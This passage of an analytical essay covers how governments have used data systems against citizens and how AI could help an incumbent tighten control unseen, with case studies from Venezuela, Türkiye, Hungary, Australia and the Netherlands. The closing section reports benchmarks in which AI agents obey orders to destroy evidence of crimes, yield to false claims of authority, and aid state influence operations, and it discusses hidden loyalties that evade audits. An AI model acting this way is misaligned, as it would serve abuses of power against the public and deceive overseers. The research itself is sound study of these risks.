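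Publishing the measures also lets incumbents manipulate them. An incumbent who knows that observers count vacant inspector posts can fill them with loyalists, so that no posts are vacant even though inspection has stopped. He can add routine audits of his own donors to even out the audit rates, pass selected cases to an agency nobody monitors, or stop publishing the data. A missing dataset is suspicious, but governments also drop datasets to save money.

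PART's complexity is a small advantage here, because an incumbent can't easily work out which variables to protect. Observers using simpler measures could get a similar benefit by choosing at random which records to examine and announcing the choice afterwards, but only where a court or a freedom-of-information law can make the government hand over the records.

### A pilot index of exposure to AI

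A pilot index released in 2026 by a small team of researchers scores how exposed a country is to democratic decline that AI could make worse, without waiting for the decline to happen. It covers 27 countries and combines 29 indicators specific to AI with 88 others on the health of democracy, grouped under five drivers: economic inequality, the information environment, splits within the elite, the state's capacity to regulate AI, and polarization. Scores range from 28.6 for China, the most exposed, to 86.2 for Denmark, the least exposed.

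All of the top ten are liberal democracies, partly because of how the ranking is designed. Three quarters of the indicators measure democracy in general, and the team included them so that an authoritarian state would score worse than a democracy with the same AI capability. The ranking also depends on how the team averages the drivers. Suppose one country scores 80 on four drivers and 30 on polarization, and another scores 68 on all five. The first ranks higher on an ordinary average, 70 to 68. On a geometric average, which penalizes a single weak driver more heavily, the first scores about 66 and ranks lower. In the pilot, New Zealand falls from 10th to 19th when the team switches to the geometric average.

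The index doesn't specify an event to predict or give a probability, so nobody can score it as right or wrong the way V-Dem scores PART. The index's team calls it an early version and invites criticism.

Its most important omission is the executive branch's own use of AI. The team leaves this out because such scenarios rest on strong assumptions about how a government would deploy the systems, which makes them hard to turn into indicators. This excludes the route by which an incumbent could most directly tighten control of the administration. The state capacity driver covers whether regulators can keep up with AI companies, so it would not capture a tax agency replacing its inspectors with software that the president's office controlled.

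## Government data systems and automation already in use

Governments have used databases to sort citizens and officials for at least twenty years. Several of these systems are well documented, including what they did, what legal cover they had and how long outsiders took to discover them. Most used simple software. In Venezuela, Türkiye and Hungary, the systems served the incumbent's political interests. In Australia and the Netherlands, officials unlawfully harmed large numbers of people with no partisan aim. These two cases give some idea of how long such a system can run in a country with free courts and newspapers.

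### Venezuela's list of petition signers

Venezuela's 1999 constitution lets voters petition for a vote to remove the president. Between November 2002 and December 2003, opponents of Hugo Chávez organized three petitions, and more than 4.7 million people signed at least one. The third forced a recall vote in August 2004, which Chávez won with over 59 percent.

A recall petition cannot be secret, because officials have to check the signatures. Chávez reminded a national television audience that signers would have to leave their names, identity card numbers and fingerprints, and a billboard in Caracas read "Your Vote is Secret, Your Signature is Not." *The Price of Political Opposition* (Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues, 2009) describes how Luis Tascón, a legislator who supported Chávez, posted the signers' names on his website. He said this would let citizens check whether the opposition had forged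 their signatures.

In the spring of 2004, the third list became a software program called Maisanta, which covered all 12.4 million registered voters. A user who typed in an identity card number saw whether that person had signed, along with the person's address, date of birth and participation in several government social programs, so its makers had combined the electoral roll with administrative records. After the recall vote, the lists disappeared from the websites and the program spread through government offices.

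Hsieh and colleagues obtained the program and matched the voters in it to respondents in the national household survey by neighborhood, date of birth and sex. They then compared the pay and employment of signers and non-signers from 1997 to 2006. The gaps between the two groups were stable until 2004. In 2005 and 2006, the earnings of signers fell by about 5 percent relative to those of non-signers, and their employment rate fell by 1.5 percentage points. The drop in employment is 1.3 points in the journal version by Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues (2011). Signers also became about a tenth less likely to hold a public sector job and more likely to work in the informal economy.

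The comparison between petitions is the best evidence that the program itself did damage. The websites had named the signers of all three petitions, but Maisanta marked only those who signed the third. These people lost 7 to 9 percent of their earnings, while those who had signed only the earlier petitions lost nothing measurable. People who had signed both the third petition and an earlier one, presumably the most determined opponents, lost about as much as those who signed only the third. This is evidence against the explanation that the third petition attracted more determined opponents, who would have suffered anyway.

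Hsieh and colleagues also checked whether signers' pay fell because of broader economic changes that hurt people like them. Non-signers in the occupations and industries where signers were common saw no clear fall in pay. But the earnings of third-petition signers had already fallen by about 3 percent in 2003 and 2004, mostly before Maisanta was in wide use, so the program probably does not explain the whole loss.

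Anyone who followed Venezuelan politics knew about the list, and within two years a book had collected the stories of people who said they had lost their jobs because of it. The scale of the punishment took longer to establish. The first estimate for the whole country came five years after the program spread, and researchers had to obtain the program to make it. An average loss of 5 percent is consistent with most signers losing nothing and a minority losing their jobs, and no single dismissal proves a political motive. In a 2008 survey, 24 percent of those who had changed jobs because of a layoff said their political opinions were the reason.

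### Türkiye's scoring of military officers

After the failed coup of July 2016, the Turkish government blamed followers of the cleric Fethullah Gülen and set out to find them in the armed forces, where members would have hidden their ties. *Algorithmic persecution in Turkey's post-coup crackdown* (Turkut and Yıldız, 2021) describes the navy's method, an Excel spreadsheet that scored officers on supposed signs of membership. Its designer, Rear Admiral Cihat Yaycı, called it a "decision support program", but it became known as the FETÖ-Meter, after FETÖ, the government's name for the movement.

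| Sign | Points |
|---|---|
| Using or downloading ByLock, a messaging app | 4.0 |
| Donating to an organization that the government had closed by decree | 3.0 |
| Having a relative whom the government had dismissed by decree | 0.05 to 2.5 |
| Taking the general staff course at the Military Academy | 0.15 to 0.7 |
| High evaluations from superiors | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Early promotion | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Serving as an attaché, with NATO or in another post abroad | 0.1 to 0.3 |
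| High graduation grades | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Marrying after a very short engagement or none | 0.05 |

A score below 1 meant monitoring, 1 to 2 a thorough investigation, 2 to 3 suspension or dismissal, and 3 or more dismissal. A relative's dismissal could therefore be enough to end an officer's career. If the points are simply added, an officer with the maximum for the staff course, evaluations, promotion, a foreign post and graduation grades would score 2.1, enough for suspension or dismissal, without any contact with the movement.

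Yaycı's unit presumably reasoned that success was weak evidence of membership because the movement had helped its members into the best schools and posts. But good officers tend to have good grades, good evaluations and early promotions together, so adding the points counts one fact, that the officer was good at the job, up to five times. Treating five reforms from one coalition agreement as five independent warnings is the same mistake.

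According to the state news agency, the unit that ran the spreadsheet profiled at least 810,000 people using records from 16 ministries and 25 other public institutions, including 19 million lines of banking data. Yaycı said that a written request was enough to get the records. The unit's authority came from an order by the commander of the navy. Turkut and Yıldız argue that the order was not a legal basis, because the constitution allows officials to process personal data only where a law provides for it or the person consents. The dismissals had a stronger legal basis because the government issued them under emergency decrees and, after the emergency ended in 2018, under an ordinary law that extended the dismissal power for three years.

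The scoring began in September 2016, and a pro-government journalist made the criteria public in a book in May 2018. Yaycı then explained the system in interviews and confirmed that the published scorecard was genuine. So the system's existence, criteria and thresholds are not in serious dispute, though public accounts differ on the number of criteria.

It is less certain how far the dismissals depended on the spreadsheet. Turkut and Yıldız write that it was the basis for every dismissal from the armed forces after the coup. The defense ministry counted 21,650 dismissed officers by April 2021. Turkut and Yıldız rely mainly on interviews with ten dismissed naval officers living in Europe as refugees or asylum seekers, whom they found through personal contacts. One, who had worked in the unit for three months, said that its lists drew on older blacklists and included people who had died. The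 testimony is valuable, but ten interviews cannot establish how more than 20,000 dismissals were decided.

V-Dem's experts could see that something was wrong without knowing about the spreadsheet, because the government's decrees came with lists of the people it dismissed. Without an emergency, an incumbent could instead use the same scores to decide promotions and transfers, which would be harder for experts to notice because governments do not publish lists of the officers they pass over.

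### Hungary's use of personal data in the 2022 election

In December 2020 the Hungarian government opened a website where people could register for a Covid-19 vaccine and tick a box allowing the government to contact them again. The mailing list grew to about 6.5 million voters. According to Human Rights Watch's *Trapped in a Web* (2022), 14 of the 16 emails from 2021 that the organization reviewed were about vaccination, but from January 2022, three months before the parliamentary election, nearly all were about politics. On February 24, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, the government told the list that the opposition wanted to send Hungarian soldiers and weapons to Ukraine, which Human Rights Watch calls a misrepresentation.

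Other state bodies did the same. The tax authority wrote to people who had claimed a tax benefit for families with children, because an emergency decree had ordered it to inform them about their refunds. The letter was signed by Orbán and attacked a former prime minister whose party belonged to the opposition alliance. Two days before the vote, the Chamber of Agriculture, which many businesses must join by law, emailed members a message from Orbán that repeated his party's campaign themes.

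The emails came to light at once, since millions of people received them, and the legal dispute took only five weeks.

| Date in 2022 | Body | Ruling on the vaccine list |
|---|---|---|
| February 28 | National Election Commission | The email of February 24 was government information, not campaigning |
| March 5 | Supreme Court | The email broke the rules on equal opportunity in elections |
| March 11 | Constitutional Court | Annulled the Supreme Court's decision, since the email served the public interest |
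| April 2 | Data protection authority | No unlawful use of data, because people had agreed to "subsequent contact" |
| April 3 | Voters | Orbán's party won two thirds of the seats |

This is close to a pure case of lawful entrenchment. Nobody denied that the government had sent the messages. One senior court found them unlawful, but within a week a court that Orbán had filled with his own appointees overruled that ruling. The same data authority did find that the Chamber of Agriculture had broken the law, and issued a warning.

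Human Rights Watch separates these documented uses from suspicions it could not confirm. Several voters received calls or text messages from Fidesz and thought it had obtained their numbers from the state. One had given his number to the Chamber of Agriculture, and another recalled giving hers only to the vaccine website. No document shows that the government passed the list to the party. The government said that people had agreed to be contacted and that it had followed the rules. The opposition also drew complaints, including 250 to the data authority about unsolicited calls and texts, but it had no state records to use. Human Rights Watch does not claim that the data decided the election.

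### Australia's Robodebt

The Robodebt scheme checked whether people on benefits had under-reported their wages. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the department took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it equally among the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to disprove it and demanded the money back if they did not.

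A student might earn A$26,000 from July to December, then lose her job and claim benefits from January to June, truthfully reporting no wages. The system would assign A$1,000 to every fortnight of the year and treat her as having failed to report that amount in each fortnight on benefits. The method is accurate only for people with steady wages all year, who are the least likely to claim benefits.

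It was also unlawful. In 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services had advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, but the proposal that the cabinet approved in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. A pilot began the following month. By the end of 2016 people were criticizing the debts in the press, and some doubted that they were legal. The department paused the scheme in January 2017 to fix what it treated as teething problems.

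Two of the checks on the department then failed. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, concluded in April 2017 that the scheme was operating lawfully. Nine years later, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior official, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation. It also found that another senior official, Mark Withnell, had misled colleagues in 2015 while they were preparing the proposal for the cabinet. It cleared the other four people whom a royal commission had referred to it, including Scott Morrison, who was the minister in 2015 and later became prime minister.

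The other check was an administrative tribunal. On March 8, 2017, tribunal member Terry Carney ruled that debts based on averaging were unlawful, and several similar rulings followed. Decisions at that level were not published, and the department never filed an appeal, which would have made the cases public. The Canberra Times quotes the royal commission's finding that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions" and continued. A government can therefore lose repeatedly in a tribunal without outside observers, including expert coders, hearing of it.

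Publicity did not stop the scheme either. Figures in the Australian Government's *Government Response* imply that about four fifths of the roughly 1.15 million reviews took place after early 2017, when the criticism was already public. The government did not stop using averaging as the sole basis for debts until November 2019, after the Solicitor-General advised that it was unlawful and while a case was before the Federal Court. The New Daily (2023) reports that the scheme wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, and that the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020.

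The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. Several would help guard against partisan misuse as well as carelessness. They include publishing the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them, creating or expanding a body to audit such systems, and publishing the tribunal's significant first-level rulings on benefits.

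### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to rank applications for childcare benefit by risk of fraud, and officials checked those it ranked highest. Parents whom officials suspected of fraud often had to repay a year's benefit or more, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority had used applicants' nationality unlawfully, including as a factor in the model.

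As in Australia, the checks were slow. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticized the treatment of several hundred families, and journalists pursued the story from 2018. The highest administrative court upheld demands for full repayment over minor faults until October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the parents had suffered an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the following month.

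Software was only part of the cause. Most of the harm came from officials' harsh reading of the law after they had selected a family, and some of the best-known victims came under suspicion through their childminding agency, not through the model. But the model shows how a biased selection rule can stay hidden. Parents whose claims were rejected could see the demand for repayment but not the ranking that had led to it.

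### How long exposure took

| System | In use from | How outsiders learned of it | Time until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maisanta, Venezuela | 2004 | The signers' names were already public | None |
| Officer scoring, Türkiye | September 2016 | A pro-government author printed the criteria | 20 months |
| Campaign emails, Hungary | January 2022 | Millions of people received them | None |
| Robodebt, Australia | April 2015 | Complaints and press coverage | About 20 months |
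| Risk model, the Netherlands | 2013 | Ombudsman, journalists, data authority | 4 to 7 years |

The three political systems became known quickly, largely because they were not meant to be secret. Maisanta frightened opponents because they knew about it, the Turkish authorities were proud of their spreadsheet, and campaign messages only work if people read them. The Australian and Dutch systems are a better guide to how long a hidden system could last, because each victim saw only their own letter. Australia's Robodebt ran for another three years after it became controversial.

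A hidden partisan system might last longer because it could target a few hundred donors instead of hundreds of thousands of claimants, and so would produce far fewer complaints. It would also be riskier to run. Australian officials could tell themselves they were recovering overpayments, but anyone who knew a system was picking out opposition donors would know it was wrong and might tell a journalist. These cases don't show which effect is stronger, because they include only systems that someone exposed or publicized.

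Nobody seems to have published an analysis of how V-Dem's public administration item moved in Australia or the Netherlands in these years. Robodebt would make a good test because its dates are clear, the item concerns how officials treat ordinary people, and the scheme affected hundreds of thousands of them. V-Dem keeps its older releases, so a researcher could check whether the 2017 release already showed a lower score for 2016, or whether experts marked that year down only after the courts and the royal commission had dealt with the scheme. If they never marked it down, the item would have missed one of the largest known failures of impartial administration in a wealthy democracy.

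### The United States in 2025 and 2026

American federal agencies publish an inventory of their AI uses every year. The latest reportedly has 3,611 entries, of which 1,818 are deployed or in pilot. The total is a poor measure of political risk because a translation tool and a program that ranks visa holders each count as one entry. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to list their uses. Entries also describe a purpose, which may not reveal the risk, as with the Australian scheme, whose stated purpose was unobjectionable.

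In April 2025 the White House budget office (OMB) told agencies to adopt AI faster and remove barriers to it. The same directive requires "high-impact" systems, meaning those that are a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, to have testing, an impact assessment, human oversight and a way to appeal. These safeguards resemble some of what the Australian royal commission recommended. But an agency's own chief AI officer, who answers to the agency's political leadership, can waive them.

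The government has also made it easier to combine databases. An executive order of March 2025 told agencies to give full access to unclassified records to officials designated by the president or agency heads, in order to find waste and fraud. In June 2025 the Supreme Court let staff of the Department of Government Efficiency use Social Security records while a lawsuit over their access continued. These documents show who may see the data, but not that anyone has used linked records against the administration's opponents, which is the claim that matters for entrenchment.

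The press reported in March 2025 that the State Department planned to use AI to search foreign students' social media for signs of support for Hamas. In September 2025 a federal judge in Boston ruled that officials had unconstitutionally targeted foreign students and academics for pro-Palestinian speech. The court did not determine what part software played in selecting them. Testimony in the case described analysts writing reports on people whose names came largely from Canary Mission, a private website that profiles critics of Israel. This method was closer to Maisanta than to an AI search, because the analysts worked largely from a list of names that someone else had compiled.

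The evidence on federal employees is weaker. Reports in April 2025, based on unnamed sources, alleged that the Department of Government Efficiency had used AI to look for hostility to Trump or Elon Musk in staff messages at one agency. No court has confirmed this. If it happened, it would be the nearest American equivalent to the Turkish scoring. Hundreds of thousands of employees were leaving the civil service at the time anyway.

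In early 2026, the Defense Department and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disagreed over who sets the limits on such systems. The department wanted AI companies to allow any lawful use of their models, but Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The administration told agencies to stop using the company's products, and Anthropic went to court. The government's argument has force, since voters can remove a president but not a software company's management, and officials would find it hard to rely on a tool whose maker can forbid a legal operation.

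A contract that permits any lawful use does not stop an incumbent from entrenching itself by lawful means. Hungary's government emailed people on its vaccine list, and the Constitutional Court's ruling made that a lawful use. A vendor's own restrictions could prevent more, but only where the incumbent needs that vendor. The Turkish navy, for example, scored its officers in Excel, which requires no specialized vendor.

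## Arguments about AI: could control of the administration tighten unseen?

Venezuela's list of petition signers and the Turkish navy's spreadsheet identified people to punish, but officials still had to carry out the punishment. Managers had to turn away job applicants, and ministers had to put officers' names in decrees. Newer AI systems can pick a case, write the decision and send it, so an incumbent who used them would need fewer willing officials. Several American legal scholars argue that this will strengthen presidents, and most of them worry about executive power in general. The narrower question for lawful entrenchment is whether an incumbent could tighten control of the administration this way without the experts who score the country noticing.

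### A bureaucracy too large to steer

The fullest case is in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025) by Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota and former Justice Department lawyer. He starts from a practical limit on presidents. The executive branch has nearly three million employees in about 400 agencies, and career officials can delay an instruction, misread it or never hear of it. Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, would give orders in the Oval Office and find that nothing happened. Rozenshtein estimates that even the most engaged presidents can personally attend to only 20 or 30 issues.

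American lawyers have long argued about the unitary executive theory, which holds that the president must control everything the executive branch does. Rozenshtein thinks the legal dispute has mattered less than it seems, because no president could have exercised that much control.

AI could remove the practical limit on a president's control of the agencies. White House staff would train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, and agencies would check their memos and recommendations against it. The model would produce an answer on wetland permits or organic labels even if the president had never thought about them. Staff would regularly show the president a sample of its decisions and correct it to keep it accurate. In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Jack Goldsmith presses Rozenshtein for an example, and Rozenshtein describes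 an "oracle" that officials would have to consult before adopting any policy.

Routine cases are easier to control. Rozenshtein guesses that individual decisions about benefits, taxes and immigration make up 99 percent of what the executive branch does by volume. He says a model could easily score every asylum application, and a White House could tune it toward refusing or admitting everyone. An agency could change that setting without firing anyone or needing a new law.

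Rozenshtein's fifth mechanism, central control, would make the other four easier to use. AI-driven attacks could keep the country in a permanent state of emergency, with surveillance built for one crisis running until the next. Software could detect every violation of every law. The government could flood social media with messages tailored to each reader, because the American guarantee of free speech does not limit what the government itself says. Finally, military AI could act in seconds and in secret, so Congress would learn of an operation only afterward.

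Rozenshtein says that tools available now or in the next few years are enough for all of this. His main evidence that central control has begun is weaker than the lecture suggests. In the lecture, he says the Department of Government Efficiency used an open model from Meta to review federal employees' replies to mass emails, and he infers that it could also have assessed their loyalty. But in his conversation with Goldsmith, he says he is relying on press reports, does not know how far the effort got, and considers the department "a sort of shambles".

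### Enforcing every law, or enforcing it on some

Enforcement bears most directly on lawful entrenchment. American agencies have far more laws than they can enforce, so they choose which violations to pursue. The Supreme Court presumes that judges should not review a decision not to enforce, because agencies must ration limited resources. Rozenshtein argues that once software can find every violation, leniency becomes a choice rather than a necessity. A president could claim that the constitutional duty to see the laws faithfully executed permits total enforcement, or even demands it. Equal-treatment challenges might fail, since a machine could treat identical violations identically. Penalties would also be harsher in practice than legislators intended, because legislators set them assuming that officials would overlook minor cases.

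Rozenshtein's example is a system that flags every visa overstay. An incumbent who wanted to stay in office would gain more by detecting every violation and punishing only some of them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, includes this kind of selective enforcement in its account of democratic backsliding. Governments have legal powers that they lack the staff to use, and cheap AI labor could let leaders use those powers against their opponents.

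Suppose software finds all 30,000 businesses in a country that have broken some filing rule. The tax office fines 3,000 of them and sends the rest a warning. Opposition donors own 600 of the 30,000, so an even-handed office would fine about 60 of theirs. If it fines 300 of theirs instead and keeps the total at 3,000, the share of other offenders who are fined falls only from 10 percent to 9.2 percent. All 300 broke the rule, so their owners would lose an appeal on the facts. Only someone with the full list of offenders, including those who got a warning, could show that the office had singled out the opposition.

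### Fewer people who could refuse or talk

Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, a research agenda by several legal scholars that the Institute for Law and AI also carries, repeats the five mechanisms from Rozenshtein's earlier work. Rozenshtein is one of its authors, so it extends his argument but does not independently confirm it. It adds an account of what human officials do that software would not do by default.

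Officials can refuse an unlawful order. The law protects them from dismissal if they do, and a later government may prosecute them if they obey. They also leak secrets. According to the agenda, for example, the My Lai massacre, the Pentagon Papers and the abuses at Abu Ghraib came to light only because employees spoke up. Governments would build AI systems to keep secrets, and might come to prefer them for the most controversial work. AI systems could also act faster than a court could order them to stop, and could attack a political rival's computers without revealing that the government was responsible.

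*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "AI henchman" for an agent that serves its principal loyally and treats the law only as a source of risk. It would avoid crimes that are easy to detect and trace, just as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit. Such an agent working for an incumbent would favor lawful or untraceable methods even if nobody told it to hide anything. Varol describes leaders choosing the same methods themselves.

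O'Keefe and colleagues also describe a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. Under current American law, the prisoner can sue the warden personally, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI agent had run the prison and done the same thing, he would have nobody to sue, because software is not a legal person and the state itself has immunity. Scholars would also lose a source of evidence, since much of what they know about selective enforcement comes from court cases.

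Forethought looks further ahead, to AI systems that outperform top human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons design. Its report describes three dangers: leaders could replace staff with AI loyal only to them, developers could build in a hidden loyalty that tests do not reveal, and a few people could have sole access to the strongest systems. Many of its scenarios end with combat robots around the White House or a president dissolving the legislature, and any democracy index would register either event.

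The less dramatic parts of Forethought's report matter more for democracy scores. Loyal software could replace staff in bodies meant to check the executive, such as electoral commissions. Exclusive access to advanced AI could give a leader better advice on dismantling checks while keeping plausible deniability. A hidden loyalty would be the worst case for an observer, because an auditor could test the software thoroughly and still wrongly conclude that it was impartial. Forethought says that secretly inserting one into a prominent system would be very difficult today, and that all three dangers depend on far more capable AI than existed when it published the report in April 2025.

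### What would have to stay hidden

Control can tighten unseen only if three conditions hold at once. Each decision must be lawful on its face, so that people who appeal argue about their own case and never get to the pattern across cases. The government must not publish a rule change, so the bias has to be in a weight, a threshold or an instruction to the software. And there must be few officials who could refuse, leak or testify.

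A rough calculation shows how much the third condition depends on the number of people involved. If each of 200 inspectors independently has a 1 percent chance of talking to a journalist in a given year, the chance that none of them does is 13 percent. If five engineers run the system instead, that chance rises to 95 percent. But an engineer sees the whole scheme rather than one suspicious instruction, and so has more reason to be alarmed. If each engineer has a 10 percent chance of talking each year, the chance that all five stay silent is 59 percent for one year and 7 percent for five years. Automation therefore makes a secret safer only if the engineers are not much more likely to talk than the inspectors were.

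The table sets the mechanisms beside the V-Dem items they should move.

| Mechanism | V-Dem item it should move | What an expert could see |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent emergency powers | Whether the legislature investigates the executive | The emergency, which governments announce |
| Enforcement against everyone | Predictable enforcement of the law | The change, though it could raise the score |
| Enforcement against chosen opponents | Public administration item | Nothing without comparing opponents' cases with others |
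| Flooding the public with government messages | Media bias | The volume, but often not the source |
| Secret, high-speed military decisions | Whether the legislature investigates the executive | Refusals to brief legislators, but not the decisions |
| A model of the leader's preferences in every agency | Public administration item | The program, but not a slight partisan tilt in it |
| AI agents in place of officials | Public administration item | The job losses, but not whom the software favors |
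| Action too fast for courts to stop | Government compliance with court rulings | The harm, but no disobedience to mark down |
| Hidden attacks on a rival's computers | Barriers to opposition parties | The damage, but not who did it |

Three of the nine rows depend on the public administration item, which barely moves the LDI on its own. That item also measures whether officials obey the law and treat like cases alike, not who controls them. For example, an AI model tuned to refuse every asylum claim would treat like cases alike. A president could gain complete control of an agency while its impartiality score correctly stayed the same. The score would have reason to fall only when he used that control against opponents, and by then the officials who might have objected could be gone.

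### What would give it away

The most ambitious versions of the scheme would be the easiest to notice. Thousands of officials would have to consult Rozenshtein's oracle, and any of them could describe it to a journalist or a legislative committee. Replacing the officials would require too many dismissals to hide. When more than 300,000 federal employees left in 2025, V-Dem's experts lowered the score on the public administration item the same year. The version most likely to go unnoticed is a modest one, in which an agency that already scores its cases by computer changes the scoring method.

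Goldsmith raises practical doubts. A president's preferences may be too unstable for a model to copy. Donald Trump said he would not have wanted a second strike on a boat that American forces had attacked off Venezuela, and Goldsmith asks whether a model could have predicted that. A president would also have to trust that the model followed his wishes, which AI developers cannot yet guarantee. A sensible president might instead want models trained on chosen experts in each department. Goldsmith is "very skeptical" that the government could build such a system within three to five years.

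Rozenshtein answers that the fair comparison is with human officials, who are also imperfect agents. He concedes that the complete version is unlikely in that period, but says that a presidency even 10 percent more powerful would be a very big change. This narrower claim is more believable but harder to check against the indices, because a yearly score could miss a 10 percent gain in control.

Unlike Rozenshtein, the US Army lawyer Jason DiNapoli expects the greater change to come from drawing information up to the president rather than pushing his preferences down (*The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, 2026). He imagines a set of AI agents, perhaps one for each department, that read classified and unclassified data and advise the president directly. He does not deny that power could become concentrated. This use of AI would be harder to detect in the democracy scores. An incumbent could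 use a model to learn which officials were stalling, or which investigations might reach his friends, without changing anything citizens experience, and none of the V-Dem items in the table would register it until he acted.

DiNapoli also points out that any secret scheme would be vulnerable because these systems generate records. Some of a president's prompts and the model's answers may fall under the Presidential Records Act, which requires the White House to preserve official documents. Congress could refuse to fund the model unless it kept logs. But a president could claim executive privilege over the records, and O'Keefe and colleagues warn that an AI henchman's memory may be erasable.

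Even so, software is easier to test for bias than a human official. An investigator can give a model a thousand files, change only the owners' political donations and see whether the ranking changes, but cannot rerun an inspector's decision in this way. Researchers were able to measure the damage in Venezuela because they had obtained the program. Such tests require access to the software, so they are more likely to expose a past government than a present one.

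Courts and vendors are further checks, though weaker than they may appear. A vendor can refuse to supply a partisan system, but Rozenshtein notes that Meta could not have stopped the use of its open model. In 2026, Gultasli interviewed Aziz Huq, Ginsburg's co-author on constitutional retrogression, for *The US Supreme Court Has Created the Conditions for Democratic Backsliding*. Huq says that the best-studied public uses of AI are in criminal law, social control and national security, where the state exercises coercive power, often opaquely. He concludes that AI is shifting power toward the state and the few firms the state depends on, such as Amazon and Palantir. A firm that depends on government contracts has less reason to refuse to supply a partisan system.

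Huq is more hopeful about the federal structure. States and localities run American elections, so a president who controlled every federal agency would still not control the vote count. He also recommends auditors' offices and independent prosecutors as checks on the executive. He cautions that studies linking changes in online media to changes in political behavior are few and often inconclusive, which makes information dominance the least well supported of Rozenshtein's mechanisms.

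Huq's interview also suggests that AI may not be the main danger. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court accepted that the president may remove almost any official in the executive branch. Huq says that prosecutors who could lose their jobs have come under immense pressure to charge people whom Trump considers opponents, including James Comey, a former director of the FBI, and Letitia James, New York's attorney general. An incumbent with that power does not need AI to put pressure on prosecutors. But those cases became famous within hours, and an incumbent who wanted to avoid publicity might still find AI useful.

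Complaints from wrongly treated people would be a weak check on hidden control, as the Australian and Dutch scandals showed. The incumbent's wish to deter others is a stronger check. Secret fines could drain an opponent's money, but they would not frighten anyone else the way the Turkish tax fines did.

### Presidential control as democratic accountability

Goldsmith asks why any of this is bad, because voters elect the president but not the bureaucracy, and presidents since Thomas Jefferson have tried to bring the bureaucracy under control. He does not see why Rozenshtein speaks of dictatorship if the AI obeys the law and the president won an election. Rozenshtein himself says that the Supreme Court's reasoning, which stresses that only the president and vice president answer to the whole nation, would logically lead to an executive branch in which every decision matched the president's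 preferences.

He gives two replies. The first is to imagine the same power in the hands of the other party. The second is that a balance between president, Congress and career officials may express the public will better than one person's preferences, and that without it policy would swing violently at every change of government. He admits that this is now an argument about democratic theory, which facts about AI cannot settle.

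Both sides can accept a narrower distinction, based on whether a use of AI affects voters' ability to replace the president. If he uses AI to make every agency apply his environmental policy, voters can judge the result and replace him, and his successor can retrain the model. Goldsmith's argument is strong in that case. It does not cover software that helps the president choose which opponents to audit or how quickly to register a rival party, or a model that runs an electoral commission. Lowering a country's score merely because its president has firm control of the civil service would mean taking a side in a constitutional dispute. V-Dem's item on impartiality avoids that, but it reacts late.

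### Do AI models refuse improper orders?

Whether AI removes a human check depends partly on how the models respond when an official asks for something improper. Researchers have tested this in several settings, mostly outside government.

Models usually refused requests that were plainly illegal. In an experiment described in *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), researchers gave eight leading models 322 prompts that sought help with violations of the laws of war, such as targeting civilians. Most models refused more than 90 percent of the time, and the best more than 98 percent. The paper calls these refusals encouraging but fragile, because they may not persist in long conversations or when the model acts with more autonomy. A model's refusal also differs from a soldier's because an official can rephrase the request and try again. If a model refuses 98 percent of attempts and each attempt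 is independent, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one of 50 attempts will succeed.

*I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested AI models, ten times each, on a scenario in which a company's chief executive orders an AI agent to cover up fraud and violent crime. In most runs, the agent followed the illegal orders. Amazon's Nova 2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 obeyed every time, DeepSeek v3.2 nine times and Grok-4 five times, while OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2 and two of Anthropic's Claude models always refused. Ten refusals out of ten are compatible with a true obedience rate of up to about 26 percent, so the models that always refused may still obey sometimes. The differences between models matter more, because a government that wanted an obedient agent could choose one.

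AI agents are particularly vulnerable to claims of authority. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), compliance with a rule fell sharply when a manager claimed to authorize an exemption or when the board had ordered cost cuts. Improper orders in a ministry would probably take the first form, with a superior saying that someone has approved an exception. Grok and DeepSeek also mostly stopped complying when the rule was worded as a recommendation instead of a requirement.

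Two other projects involve states more directly. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models from eight providers on requests to help an authoritarian state influence opinion in another country, and most could be induced to help at least some of the time. Rates of fact-checking ranged from 3.2 to 80.8 percent across models. All but one of the Chinese models were 55 to 78 percentage points less likely to help with well-founded claims critical of China than with matched harmless ones. A model can therefore favour the country where it was built, which matters for governments that buy AI from abroad. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is closer to ordinary administration. It tests agents on innocent requests that they could fulfil either lawfully or in breach of European Union rules on matters such as data protection and discrimination.

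*PowerBench* (2026) comes closest to the problem of entrenchment. It tests how willingly models help with requests that would give someone more power or take it from others, and whether their answers depend on the user's nationality, the language, the people affected, or whether a person or another AI agent is asking. It also cites a finding that eight models preferred democratic values and leaders but became more favorable to authoritarian figures when researchers wrote to them in Mandarin.

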